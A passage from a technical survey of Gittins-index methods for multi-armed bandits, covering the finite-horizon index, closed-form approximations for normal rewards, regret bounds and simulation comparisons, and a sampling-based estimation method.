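Knowing the horizon reduces regret by about 1.6 successes for success-or-failure arms, a little under two standard errors. For normal arms it makes no measurable difference, although Farias and Gutin cite this test as evidence that the true horizon is worth knowing. Using a wrong horizon has a larger effect. An effective horizon ten times too long adds 3.6 to the regret with success-or-failure arms and about 9.5 with normal arms. One ten times too short adds a similar amount with normal arms and has the largest standard error of the fixed non-zero factors, which is consistent with a rule that occasionally abandons the best arm permanently.

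A fixed discount factor is also a crude way to use a known horizon, because it values information as highly in the last round as in the first. Min and colleagues tested an index that accounts for the number of remaining rounds and so explores less as the end approaches. On their ten normal arms, its regret was 39.40, about a fifth lower than OGI(1)'s, but each run took 30 seconds instead of 1.6.

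## The finite-horizon Gittins index for a fixed number of rounds

In 1956, before the Gittins index existed, Bradt, Johnson and Karlin introduced an index that accounts for the number of rounds left. They considered a player who chooses between an uncertain arm and an arm with a known success rate over a fixed number of undiscounted rounds.

Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, defines it through a game. There are r rounds left. In each one the player may pay λ to pull the arm and keep the reward, or stop for good. If Y₁, Y₂, … are the rewards, the game is worth

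V(belief, r) = max over 0 ≤ τ ≤ r of E[ (Y₁ − λ) + (Y₂ − λ) + … + (Y_τ − λ) ],

where the player chooses the number of pulls τ using a stopping rule, as before. The finite-horizon Gittins index is the smallest λ at which V is 0, so that the player gains nothing by starting. Paying λ to pull is equivalent to giving up a fixed payment of λ, so λ is still the retirement reward. The index is also the highest expected reward per pull that any stopping rule with between 1 and r pulls can achieve.

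### The untried arm with a few rounds left

With one round left there is no time to use any information, so the index is the mean, 0.5 for Beta(1, 1). With two rounds left, a first success raises the mean to 2/3 and a first failure lowers it to 1/3. For any λ between these values the player pulls again only after a success, and the first pull is worth

0.5 − λ + 0.5 × (2/3 − λ) = 0.833 − 1.5λ,

which is zero at λ = 0.556. The same arithmetic gives the index for longer games.

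| Rounds left | Index of Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.616 |
| 5 | 0.636 |
| 6 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 0.698 |

The index never falls as the number of rounds left, r, increases, because a player can always ignore an extra round. With ten rounds left, it is close to 0.703, the discounted index at γ = 0.9, which also has an effective horizon of ten rounds.

If the doctor's old treatment works 65% of the time, the table shows that the untried treatment is worth trying only if at least six patients remain. This threshold is exactly optimal, because Bradt, Johnson and Karlin proved that the index rule is optimal when only one arm is uncertain. A doctor who returns to the old treatment never switches back, because the new treatment's index can only fall as the patients run out. Under the rising discount factor of the previous section, an unused arm's index rises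 instead.

### Why the rule is not optimal with several uncertain arms

Suppose two patients remain, and the doctor can choose between the untried treatment and one with ten successes and eight failures. The tested treatment's state is Beta(11, 9), with mean 0.55. Its index with two rounds left is 0.558, above the untried treatment's 0.556, so the index rule selects it.

If the doctor gives the first patient the tested treatment, its mean becomes 0.571 after a success or 0.524 after a failure. Both are above the untried treatment's mean of 0.5, so the doctor will use the tested treatment again for the second patient, and the expected number of successes is 1.100. If the doctor starts with the untried treatment instead, they can keep it after a success and switch to the tested one after a failure. The expected number of successes is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108.

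The index overvalues information about the tested treatment because it is calculated as if the doctor could fall back on a reward of 0.558, which would make the first result worth knowing. The real fallback in the last round is the untried treatment, whose index has by then dropped from 0.556 to 0.5 although nobody has used it. The Gittins index theorem requires that an arm's state change only when the player pulls it, but here every arm changes as time passes. Villar and colleagues therefore treat the index as a Whittle index, with the number of remaining patients as part of each arm's state.

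Tor Lattimore's *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* gives an example with normal rewards in which the index rule is not optimal. Two rounds remain, the reward variance is 1, and the beliefs about the two arms have variances of 1 and 1/2. The first arm has mean 0. The index rule selects the second arm if its mean is above 0.082, but the optimal policy does so only above 0.116. Between these values the rule picks the wrong arm, which loses at most about 0.035. Lattimore also notes that Kaufmann and two co-authors claimed in 2012, without proof, that the rule was optimal.

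The rule remains popular because its losses are small wherever researchers have been able to measure them. Kaufmann computed the optimal policy for two success-or-failure arms and games of up to 70 rounds, then simulated the optimal policy and the index rule a million times each, with success rates drawn from a flat prior. Their regret curves nearly coincide.

### Computing a table that includes the clock

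For a given λ, the value of a state follows from a backward recursion:

V(state, r) = max{ mean − λ + E[V(next state, r − 1)], 0 }, with V(state, 0) = 0.

This is the calibration recursion for the discounted index with γ = 1 and an end value of 0, which is exact for a finite horizon. Computing one index with r rounds left involves r(r + 1)/2 states, or about 500,000 for 1,000 rounds.

For a game of T rounds, a complete table for a success-or-failure arm has one entry for each combination of successes, failures and rounds left, for a total of T(T + 1)(T + 2)/6. That is 171,700 entries for 100 rounds and about 167 million for 1,000. A discounted index table that covers the same beliefs has about 500,000 entries for 1,000 rounds. Calibration on a grid of payments goes through the whole finite-horizon table once for each payment λ, so a grid with a spacing of 0.001 takes about 167 billion steps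 for 1,000 rounds.

In 2005, Niño-Mora proposed an exact alternative that treats the finite-horizon problem as a restless bandit, in which arms can change without being pulled. For an arm with n states and a horizon of T rounds, the number of arithmetic operations grew as T³n³. His *Computing a Classic Index for Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2011) reduced this to T²n³ by reorganizing the algorithm into T stages, each building on the one before. With a horizon of 100 rounds, the newer algorithm needs roughly 100 times fewer operations.

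Even T²n³ operations are far too many for a learning arm, because its number of states grows with the square of T. But each belief about a success-or-failure arm leads to only two others, so the number of operations in Niño-Mora's method depends only on T. The method still needs a lot of memory. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, notes that the published comparison of this method with calibration required several gigabytes for horizons of up to 100. He concludes that calibration to at most four digits is the only practical method for longer games.

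Normal rewards are easier in this respect, because the shift property described earlier removes the mean from the table. The table is then indexed only by the number of pulls and the number of rounds left, and has about 50 million entries for 10,000 rounds. Lattimore computes them with the same backward recursion and approximates the value function by quadratic pieces. The function is convex in the mean, so a few pieces fit it well, and the expected value of a quadratic piece under a normal distribution has an explicit formula. The running time grows as T² times the number of pieces.

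The computation took about 17 hours on eight processor cores for 10,000 rounds, which Lattimore considers roughly the practical limit. Simulating the policy is very fast once the table exists. Kaufmann reached only 1,000 rounds with success-or-failure arms, which lack that symmetry.

### Bounds for normal rewards

To avoid the table altogether, Lattimore looked for a formula. Suppose the belief about an arm is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and the reward variance is 1. The index can be written as

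index = μ + σ√(2 log β),

and the question is how β depends on σ² and the number of rounds left. Lattimore proved that

c · min{ r/(log r)^(3/2), rσ²/(log rσ²)^(1/2) } ≤ β ≤ r/(log r)^(3/2),

where c is a positive constant that the proof does not determine. In the lower bound, any logarithm below 1 counts as 1.

The upper bound comes from an idealized player who pulls the arm r times if its true mean is above λ and once if it is below. OGI(1) uses the same assumption, which without discounting gives the one-step equation at γ = 1 − 1/r. For an untried success-or-failure arm with ten rounds left, the bound is 0.760 and the exact index is 0.698.

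The index is the maximum over all stopping rules, so the value of any one rule is a lower bound. Lattimore constructed a suboptimal rule for this purpose. The player pulls the arm a minimum number of times, then stops as soon as its average reward falls below λ by a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the arm's true mean is above λ, the player has at least an even chance of never stopping early, and so makes at least r/2 pulls on average. If the mean is below λ by a gap g, the player stops after a number of pulls of order 1/g², up to a logarithmic factor.

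The powers of the logarithm in the lower bound affect regret because they control the probability that the best arm's index falls well below the arm's true mean, after which the player may neglect that arm for the rest of the game. The resulting loss can grow in proportion to T, so Lattimore needed this probability to be of order (log T)/T. With a higher power of the logarithm, the regret guarantee would no longer be logarithmic.

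### Two cheap formulas

Lattimore turned the lower bound into a usable index by choosing c = 1/4, the value that best matched the exact index in his computations:

β = max{ 1, ¼ · min[ r/(log r)^(3/2), rσ²/(log rσ²)^(1/2) ] }.

The formula takes a few arithmetic operations and works for any number of rounds. The printed version omits the rule that replaces logarithms below 1 with 1, and without that rule the formula divides by zero in the last round.

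The formula is cruder than the exact index near the end of the game. It gives the mean when β is 1, which happens when fewer than 22 rounds remain, or when an arm has had k pulls and fewer than about 5k rounds remain. The exact index stays above the mean until the last round.

Kaufmann derived another approximation from bounds that Apostolos Burnetas and Katehakis published in 2003. It applies to a broad class of reward distributions, including success-or-failure and normal rewards. For an arm with average reward m after k pulls in the first t rounds, the index is approximately the largest q for which

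k · d(m, q) ≤ log((T − t)/k),

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. For normal rewards with variance 1, d(m, q) is (m − q)²/2, so the index is

m + √( (2/k) · log((T − t)/k) ).

Kaufmann's exploration term contains log((T − t)/k), so it shrinks as the rounds run out and reaches zero when the arm has been pulled as many times as there are rounds left. Ordinary upper-confidence-bound rules use log t instead, so their bonus for an arm that is not being pulled keeps growing, even in the last few rounds.

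For a normal arm with 1,000 rounds left and a flat prior, σ² is 1/k. The table shows how far above the average reward the index is under each formula. The exact index lies between the upper and lower bounds in the rows for one pull of lookahead.

| Amount added to the average reward | After 1 pull | After 10 pulls | After 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann's approximation | 3.72 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
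| Lattimore's upper bound | 2.83 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| One pull reveals the true mean (upper bound) | 2.44 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Lattimore's formula with c = 1/4 | 2.29 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Nothing learned after one pull (lower bound) | 1.72 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Kaufmann's approximation is at least 1.28 too high after one pull. It is valid in the limit of many remaining rounds, but at a thousand rounds the power of the logarithm it omits is not yet negligible. Lattimore's formula stays between the bounds in all three columns. He plotted it against the exact index for horizons up to 10,000 with σ² = 1, and for up to 100 pulls with 1,000 rounds left, and judged the fit relatively good.

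### What the regret guarantees cover

Lattimore's main theorem concerns the exact index with a flat normal prior, where the player begins by pulling each arm once. If arm i's mean is Δᵢ below the best, the regret over T rounds is at most

c · (sum over the worse arms of (log T)/Δᵢ + Δᵢ)

for some constant c that does not depend on the arms. The standard UCB rule, which adds a bonus proportional to √(log t/k) to each arm's average, has a guarantee of the same form. A second bound, for when the gaps are unknown, grows as √(dT log T) with d arms. It exceeds the best achievable rate by a factor of √(log T).

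The proof is difficult because the index is lower than the UCB index and falls towards the arm's average reward as the game ends, so the player could neglect a good arm in the second half. Lattimore shows that the player has usually pulled a nearly optimal arm often enough in the first half for its average reward alone to prevent bad arms from being chosen. The same argument applies to the formula with c = 1/4 and, when there are two arms, to the Bayes-optimal policy.

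With other normal priors, the regret still grows as log T in the long run, but the player may do much worse in a game of realistic length. A prior that makes regret unusually low for one arm must make it significantly higher for the others.

The theorem for OGI matches the Lai–Robbins constant for success-or-failure rewards, but these results do not. Lattimore doubts that the finite-horizon index achieves the optimal constant, because a failure probability of (log T)/T adds a term to the regret that also grows as log T. Kaufmann regards the question as open, but she proved that two related rules attain the optimal constant. One, kl-UCB-H⁺, replaces log((T − t)/k) with log(T(log T)^c/k), where c is at least 7, so its exploration term no longer falls as the end approaches.

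### Simulations

Lattimore compared the exact index with UCB, Thompson sampling and OCUCB, his variant of UCB for a known horizon, which has the bonus √((3/k) · log(2T/t)). In every test the best arm had mean 0 and the others shared a lower mean, which Lattimore varied. Kaufmann tested the exact index on two pairs of success rates, 5% against 15% and 75% against 80%, with 10,000 simulated games for each pair.

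| Test | Rewards | Arms | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore, exact index | Normal | 2, 5 and 10 | 1,000 and 10,000 | Much better than UCB and Thompson sampling, usually slightly better than OCUCB |
| Lattimore, exact index | Normal | 2 | 2,000 | Almost the same as the Bayes-optimal policy |
| Lattimore, c = 1/4 formula | Normal | 5 | 1,000 | Reasonably close to the exact index |
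| Lattimore, c = 1/4 formula | Normal | 5 | 50,000 | Better than UCB and Thompson sampling, slightly worse than OCUCB |
| Kaufmann, exact index | Success-or-failure | 2 | 1,000 | Clearly the best rule at low success rates, competitive at high ones |

The 50,000-round test is the most useful for judging the approximate formula, because it is five times longer than the longest game for which Lattimore could compute the exact index. In this test, the formula loses the small advantage that the exact index usually has over OCUCB. OCUCB is just as fast to compute, so the case for using the formula instead is weak in this setting. With two arms, Lattimore found that OCUCB does better than the Bayes-optimal policy in the worst case but has higher regret when the gap between the arms is large.

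In all of Lattimore's tests, the suboptimal arms are equally bad, so the tests cover a narrow range of problems. Kaufmann did not simulate her approximation with log((T − t)/k), so the evidence for it comes indirectly from the related kl-UCB-H⁺. In a test with five arms, exponentially distributed rewards and 20,000 rounds, kl-UCB-H⁺ improved on ordinary kl-UCB and was competitive with Thompson sampling. With 5 to 20 success-or-failure arms, its Bayesian regret also grew at close to the lowest possible rate. These results support making the exploration term depend on the number of pulls, but they don't test whether it should shrink with the number of rounds left.

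### Jacko's objection

Jacko argues that researchers have greatly overestimated how hard it is to compute the optimal policy for two arms. His survey lists published calculations for two success-or-failure arms, none of which went beyond about 240 rounds. His Julia program solved a 300-round problem in under two seconds, and problems of about 1,000 rounds in minutes, 2,000 in hours and 4,000 in days. An ordinary computer with 32 GB of memory could store the whole policy for up to 1,440 rounds, and could find the value of the game and the best first choice for up to 4,440.

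The index needs a much smaller table than the optimal policy, but its savings in computation and storage are not as large. For 1,000 rounds the optimal policy has to cover about 42 billion combinations of successes and failures on the two arms, while the index table has 167 million entries. But each entry requires a search over λ, and with a grid of 1,000 payments the calibration takes about 167 billion steps, which is more than the number of combinations. The saving in storage is also smaller than the difference in table size, because an index is a 64-bit number and an optimal decision takes only two bits. Jacko concludes that the index is usually preferable only from around 1,000 rounds, and then only for someone who needs a stored table to run simulations or an actual trial.

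Kaufmann's longest test of the exact index had two arms and 1,000 rounds, the most she could compute. Jacko's program solves a problem of that size exactly in minutes, so there is little reason to use an approximation for two success-or-failure arms and up to a few thousand rounds.

Jacko's second objection is that an approximate Gittins index may do no better than the myopic rule, which always pulls the arm with the highest mean. He cites a 2016 paper by Vishal Ahuja and John Birge, which reports results for 96 rounds. His reasons are that programs for the Gittins index cut off the horizon and use a discount factor below 1, although an undiscounted game requires a factor of 1. These reasons apply to the discounted index when it is used as a substitute in a finite game, but not to the finite-horizon index, whose recursion ends with the game and contains no discount factor. Jacko also considers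 the finite-horizon version more accurate.

The objection does not always hold, even for the discounted index. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017), a study of clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes, reports that a discounted index with a well-chosen discount factor performed almost identically to the finite-horizon index in most trials, with less computation. The weakness is that performance depends on the choice of discount factor, as the fixed-horizon tests of OGI(1) also showed.

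Jacko evaluated about a dozen rules exactly for two arms and 120 to 2,400 rounds, with success rates of 10% against 30%, 30% against 50%, 50% against 70% and 70% against 90%. The myopic rule was worse than almost all the others in every case, because it often settles on the worse arm. The Bayes-optimal policy had the lowest regret except at 10% against 30%, where the knowledge-gradient rule beat it. The usual forms of UCB had five to ten times the regret of the optimal policy. Jacko did not include the finite-horizon index, but in Kaufmann's and Lattimore's results it was very close to the optimum for two arms at 70 and 2,000 rounds, so it would comfortably beat the myopic rule at Jacko's longer horizons. In a game of a few dozen rounds the difference is smaller, since the index approaches the mean as the end nears.

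For 1,000 rounds, adding a third arm raises the number of combinations from 42 billion to about 1.4 quadrillion, while the index table stays the same size and serves every arm. Jacko limits his argument to two arms and agrees that index rules become important beyond that. But the comparisons with the optimal policy also stop at two arms. With five or ten arms, Lattimore could show only that the index beats other practical rules, so how much reward it loses there compared with the optimal policy is unknown.

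## Closed-form approximations for normally distributed rewards

Lookahead calculations take longest when γ is close to 1, which is also where a formula for normally distributed rewards works best. With little discounting per pull, the player's belief changes almost continuously, and the stopping problem turns into one that needs solving only once.

### The posterior mean as Brownian motion

If an arm's rewards have variance σ² and the belief about its true mean is N(μ, v), with mean μ and variance v, then each reward shifts the belief's mean by a random amount that averages zero and reduces the belief's variance. When the variance falls from v to v′, the shift has variance v − v′. For an N(0, 1) belief and σ² = 1, the successive shifts have variances of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1, the belief's initial variance.

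Brownian motion is a continuous random path whose change over any interval is normally distributed, with a variance equal to the interval's length. If time is measured by how much the posterior variance has fallen, the posterior mean follows a Brownian motion that the player sees only when a reward arrives.

Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, shows that with a continuous discount rate of c = −log γ, the original problem differs from the continuous one only in that the player may retire only after a whole number of pulls. In the diffusion approximation, the player can retire at any moment and so has more plans to choose from, which is why the continuous index is always above the true one. The gap is small when one pull involves little discounting, which Chick and Gans, in *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems*, give as the condition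 for trusting the approximation.

### One boundary for every arm

The shift and scale symmetries described earlier already remove the mean and the noise from the problem. In continuous time the discount factor drops out as well. Two new variables are enough:

s = v/(cσ²)  and  z = (λ − μ)/(σ√c).

The first variable, s, is roughly the effective horizon divided by the number of observations behind the belief. This is because a belief with variance v is equivalent to n = σ²/v observations, and 1/c, which is 9.5 at γ = 0.9 and 99.5 at γ = 0.99, is close to the effective horizon. The second variable measures how far the retirement payment lies above the mean.

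In these variables every arm poses the same problem, and its solution is a single curve b(s). The player retires when z reaches b(s), and therefore

index = μ + σ√c · b(s) = μ + √v · Ψ(s),  where Ψ(s) = b(s)/√s.

Ψ(s) is the number of standard deviations by which the index exceeds the mean. An arm with one observation's worth of evidence at γ = 0.9 has s = 9.5, and one with ten observations at γ = 0.99 has s = 9.9, so Ψ(s) is almost the same for both.

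There is no exact formula for b, but its two ends are known. When s is small, the player has seen so much that the belief barely narrows any further. The mean then moves at a nearly constant rate, with a standard deviation of v/σ per pull, and the best stopping point is that rate divided by √(2c). This gives b(s) ≈ s/√2. John Bather proved in 1983 that s/√2 is an upper bound for every s, and that Ψ never falls as s rises. For large s, Fu Chang and Tze Leung Lai showed in 1987 that

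Ψ(s) ≈ √(2 log s − log log s − log 16π).

### Two fits to the curve

Monica Brezzi and Lai filled in the middle in *Optimal Learning and Experimentation in Bandit Problems* (2002), using numerical calculations. Yao reprints their formula:

| Range of s | Ψ(s) |
|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | √(s/2) |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.49 − 0.11/√s |
| 1 to 5 | 0.63 − 0.26/√s |
| 5 to 15 | 0.77 − 0.58/√s |
| above 15 | √(2 log s − log log s − log 16π) |

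Stephen Chick and Noah Gans came to the same curve from a different problem. In *Simulation Selection Options* (2009), a company simulates a project before deciding whether to build it, and every day of simulation delays the profits. Chick and Gans prove that the stopping boundary is the one Brezzi and Lai studied. Warren Powell and Ilya Ryzhov's textbook *Optimal Learning* (2012) reproduces their fit:

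| Range of s | b(s) |
|---|---|
| up to 1/7 | s/√2 |
| 1/7 to 100 | exp(−0.02645 (log s)² + 0.89106 log s − 0.4873) |
| above 100 | √s · √(2 log s − log log s − log 16π) |

The two agree at the ends and differ widely in between.

| s | Ψ(s), Brezzi and Lai | Ψ(s), Chick and Gans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| 13.3 | 0.61 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.56 |
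| 100 | 1.94 | 2.12 |
| 396 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

A worked example by Chick and Gans helps to choose between the two approximations. A company uses simulation to decide whether to build a project. It discounts profits at 10% a year, each simulation run takes 20 minutes, and the results have a standard deviation of $10 million. After 274 days, or about 19,700 runs, the company should build if the average result is at least $100,000. That threshold is 1.40 standard errors above zero, at s = 13.3. Chick and Gans's fit gives 1.42, and Brezzi and Lai's gives 0.61.

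The middle pieces of Brezzi and Lai's formula are too low. The formula also breaks Bather's rule that Ψ never decreases, because it drops from 0.32 to 0.24 at s = 0.2.

Chick and Gans's fit has a smaller fault of the same kind at s = 100, where it switches to Chang and Lai's expression and falls from 2.12 to 1.94. For an N(0, 1) arm with unit noise, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.991 therefore lowers the computed index from 2.12 to 1.99, although the true index rises. Chang and Lai's expression becomes more accurate as s grows. In the same example, the company should build after 663 runs if the average is at least $1 million, or 2.57 standard errors. At that point s is 396 and the expression gives 2.50, which is 3% too low.

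### Yao's correction for whole pulls

A player who can stop only after a whole pull tends to overshoot the boundary. Herman Chernoff found in 1965 that if the stopping times are a small interval δ apart, the boundary moves by about 0.583√δ. The constant comes from the average overshoot of a random walk with normally distributed steps.

Yao applies this to the index. For σ² = 1, the first pull uses up v²/(1 + v) of the variance, so the corrected formula is

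index ≈ μ + √v · Ψ(v/c) − 0.583 · v/√(1 + v).

The amount subtracted is 0.583 times the standard deviation of the next shift in the mean. It needs no search and no table.

The argument is heuristic because Chernoff's result assumes equally spaced stopping times, while the shifts of the posterior mean get smaller with each pull. Yao expects the correction to work when v is small and v/c is not too close to zero.

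### How close the formulas come

The table compares the formulas in four cases, all with mean 0 and unit noise. The first two columns are for the N(0, 1) arm, whose exact index comes from backward recursion. The exact values in the last two columns come from John Gittins's 1989 tables, which Yao reprints in rescaled form.

| Method | v = 1, γ = 0.9 | v = 1, γ = 0.99 | v = 1/10, γ = 0.99 | v = 1/100, γ = 0.99 |
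|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact index | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.353 | 0.055 |
| Brezzi and Lai | 0.58 | 1.94 | 0.185 | 0.038 |
| Brezzi and Lai, corrected | 0.17 | 1.53 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| Chick and Gans | 1.30 | 2.12 | 0.415 | 0.061 |
| Chick and Gans, corrected | 0.88 | 1.71 | 0.359 | 0.056 |
| OGI(1) | 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.544 | 0.172 |

None of the formulas is accurate for an N(0, 1) arm at γ = 0.9. The first pull alone removes half of the variance, so treating the process as continuous makes little sense. Brezzi and Lai's value of 0.58 is below 0.64, the lower bound from one pull of lookahead. At γ = 0.99 their corrected value of 1.53 is only 3% too low, but this is luck, because Chang and Lai's expression is too low at s = 99.5 and that offsets an error in the other direction.

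After ten observations, Chick and Gans's fit with Yao's correction is within 3% of Gittins's value at γ = 0.7, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995, but 10% too low at γ = 0.5.

Yao did not make this comparison and applied the correction only to Brezzi and Lai's formula, where it often increased the error. With ten observations and γ = 0.99, the uncorrected value is already about half the true index, so subtracting the correction makes it less accurate. Yao's statement that the uncorrected approximations are too high is true of the exact boundary, but several entries for Brezzi and Lai's formula in Yao's own table are too low.

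Yao's remedy is to average the corrected formula with a second one that uses b(s) = s/√2 everywhere:

index ≈ μ + v/√(2c) − 0.583 · v/√(1 + v).

The first formula usually underestimates the index, and the second usually overestimates it. With ten observations at γ = 0.99, the average of the two is 0.390, while the true index is 0.353. The average is not suitable for arms with little evidence, since the second formula alone gives 6.64 for the N(0, 1) arm at γ = 0.99.

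OGI(1) is closer to the Gittins index than Chick and Gans's uncorrected fit for the N(0, 1) arm, but much further off after a hundred observations. A player can compute both and use the smaller. OGI(1) is never too low, so whenever the fit is too high, the smaller value is the more accurate one.

### Patient players and confidence bounds

Chang and Lai's expression has the form of an upper confidence bound, and the quantile result of Russo makes the link exact for a fixed normal belief. In symbols, as γ approaches 1,

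index = μ + √v · Φ⁻¹(γ) + an error that shrinks to zero,

where Φ⁻¹(γ) is the γ-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Russo credits Chang and Lai with the original discovery, but considers their analysis so complex that few bandit researchers know of it.

Russo's proof rescales the belief to N(0, 1) and bounds the index above and below by considering two simple players. The first player learns the arm's true mean R after one pull, as in OGI(1), so the highest payment λ that this player would turn down satisfies λ = γ/(1 − γ) · E[(R − λ)⁺]. Since E[(R − λ)⁺] shrinks about as fast as e^(−λ²/2), λ grows like √(2 log(1/(1 − γ))).

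The second player always pulls the arm L times, then keeps it forever if the posterior mean is above λ and otherwise retires. The value of this plan gives a lower bound. Russo sets L to σ² · (log(1/(1 − γ)))². With unit noise and γ = 0.9999, L is 85 pulls out of an effective horizon of 10,000, so the trial period loses little reward. It also leaves little uncertainty, because the posterior variance is then at most 1/L. The lower bound therefore also grows like √(2 log(1/(1 − γ))), as does the γ-quantile, with differences that vanish as γ approaches 1.

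For the N(0, 1) arm, the gap between the γ-quantile and the index closes slowly as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the quantile is 2.33 and the index is 1.58. At γ = 0.999999, an effective horizon of a million rounds, the quantile is 4.75 and the index is at most 4.12, the upper bound from OGI(1).

The result also holds the noise fixed while γ rises, though noise matters a great deal in practice. Suppose the rewards of an N(0, 1) arm have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. By the scale symmetry, its index at γ = 0.99 is ten times the last exact value in the table, or 0.55, while the quantile is still 2.33. Russo warns that upper-confidence-bound rules can waste pulls on arms that are too noisy to learn about in the time available. The diffusion formulas account for noise through s, and the corrected Chick–Gans value for this arm is 0.56.

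For success-or-failure arms, by contrast, Frank Kelly showed in *Multi-armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* (1981) that as γ approaches 1, the optimal policy approaches the least-failures rule, which chooses the arm with the fewest failures and breaks ties by the most successes. The one-step equation suggests why. For a Beta(a, b) belief, OGI(1) falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/(b + 1)). As γ approaches 1, OGI(1) therefore gets closer to 1 for an arm with a smaller b than for one with a larger b, however many successes the second arm has had.

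### The formulas in play

Brezzi and Lai's formula also covers other kinds of reward, with v as the variance of the belief and σ² as the variance of a reward at the current mean. For Beta(a, b), s is then 1/((a + b + 1)c). The R function *GittinsBrezziLaiPolicy*, from Nth Iteration Labs, computes the index from the discount factor and each arm's successes and failures. Yao calls the results for success-or-failure arms fairly accurate. For the untried arm, the formula gives 0.640 at γ = 0.9, where the exact value is 0.703, and 0.891 at γ = 0.99, where the exact value is 0.870.

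Farias and Gutin tested the formula in play by substituting it for OGI(1) in their ten-arm, 1,000-round simulations, with the same rising discount factor.

| Index | Regret, normal rewards | Regret, success-or-failure |
|---|---|---|
| OGI(1) | 49.19 | 18.12 |
| Brezzi and Lai's formula | 58.54 | 23.50 |
| Approximation from Powell and Ryzhov | 47.64 | not tested |

Brezzi and Lai's formula raised regret by 19% with normal rewards and by 30% with success-or-failure rewards, and both increases are several times their standard errors. The likely reason is that the formula undervalues further learning at intermediate values of s, so the player gives up on arms too soon. In these games the effective horizon runs from about 100 to 1,100 rounds, so an arm with ten pulls has an s between 10 and 110, and the formula is too low over most of that range.

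The size of the gap is less certain than the standard errors suggest. The formula's regret has a larger standard error than OGI(1)'s (2.14 against 1.61), even though its interquartile range is narrower (46 to 68, against 17 to 73). Farias and Gutin may have used different numbers of trials in the two tests, or a few runs with the formula may have had very high regret.

The approximation from Powell and Ryzhov's book, which served as the near-exact index for normal rewards in the earlier comparison, did slightly better than OGI(1). The difference of 1.55 is about one standard error, but regret was also lower at all three quartiles. Farias and Gutin attribute the improvement to a closer match with the Gittins index, and note that the match improves as an arm's variance falls. The comparison above supports this explanation for arms with ten or more observations, but not for a fresh N(0, 1) arm,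 whose index the approximation overestimates by more than OGI(1) does. That error does little harm here, because all ten arms start with the same belief and a good player would try most of them early anyway.

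## Sampling, learned estimates and precomputed tables

The closed-form formulas work because a mean and a variance describe a normal belief completely, but many other beliefs can't be fully described by a few numbers. Baas and colleagues point to clinical trials in which outcomes are survival times, the prior has heavier tails than a normal distribution, or patients fall into groups that respond differently. In these cases there is often no formula for the updated belief, and so no list of states and probabilities to use for calibration. A computer can usually still simulate the next patient's result and the updated belief, and Baas and colleagues estimate the index from these simulations alone.

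### Simulated paths instead of exact expectations

As in the truncation bound described earlier, the player must retire after N pulls, or sooner if the belief's mean leaves a chosen range, so the computed index is slightly too low.

Suppose the belief's mean is m₀ before the first pull, m₁ before the second, and so on. Compared with retiring at once on λ, a player who pulls t times and then retires has a discounted loss of

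Z_t = (λ − m₀) + γ(λ − m₁) + … + γ^(t−1)(λ − m_(t−1)).

When λ equals the index, the best stopping rule has an expected loss of zero. Baas and colleagues use Chen and Goldberg's 2018 method, which needs only simulated paths, instead of finding that rule by dynamic programming.

The computer simulates many paths, takes the lowest loss on each, and averages these minimums. The result, A₁, is the expected loss of a player who can see the whole path in advance, so it is lower than any real player can achieve. To correct for this, the method subtracts from each Z_t the hindsight minimum that the player would expect given the results so far. The adjusted losses are never negative, and the expected loss of every stopping rule is A₁ plus its expected adjusted loss. The player therefore faces the same kind of problem again with smaller losses, and repeating the step gives

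lowest expected loss = A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + …

After K terms, the remaining error is at most the width of Z's range divided by K + 1. All terms after the first are nonnegative, so stopping early understates the loss and makes the index too high. This error has the opposite sign to the truncation error.

Hindsight gives a player little advantage on success-or-failure arms. At γ = 0.8, the untried arm has an index of 0.641, and the estimate with K = 1 is 0.643. After a first failure, the belief's mean recovers so slowly that even an unbroken run of successes would not make up the loss, so a player who sees the future also retires.

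Larger values of K take a lot of computation. Estimating the hindsight minimum at time t requires new simulations that share the path up to t and then continue independently, and each further term requires another layer of these simulations nested inside the previous ones.

Baas and colleagues search for λ by stochastic approximation, which raises λ a little when the estimated loss is negative and lowers it a little when the estimate is positive. The steps shrink as the search continues. Bisection would be risky because the loss estimates are noisy, and one bad estimate could make it discard the half of the interval that contains the index.

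### What the error bounds guarantee

Baas and colleagues prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. With K and the number of continuations fixed, the limit still contains the errors from hindsight and truncation. With steps of constant size, the estimates stay near the limit, and their average squared distance from it is proportional to the step size. Under stronger conditions, the random error after m steps is approximately normal and shrinks as 1/√m.

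The last result gives the stopping criterion. In the tests, the search ends when a 95% confidence interval for the limit extends 0.001 to either side of the estimate. This interval covers only the random error. A separate theorem gives an interval for the exact index after a finite number of steps, which also accounts for the errors from truncation and hindsight.

The second interval is too wide to use in practice. The theoretical guarantee of an error below 0.001 from the hindsight approximation, for the untried arm at γ = 0.8, requires K of about 37,800 and 8 billion continuations at each point. In the experiment, K = 2 with a single continuation was that accurate. For an N(0, 1) arm with unit noise, the theory also requires an allowed range of −75 to 75 for the mean, although the mean will almost never move beyond 4.

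The reward guarantee in their paper requires an error of 0.001 to limit the player's total loss to 0.1 at γ = 0.8. The method can therefore guarantee a nearly optimal policy in principle, but the computation is infeasible.

### Accuracy on familiar arms

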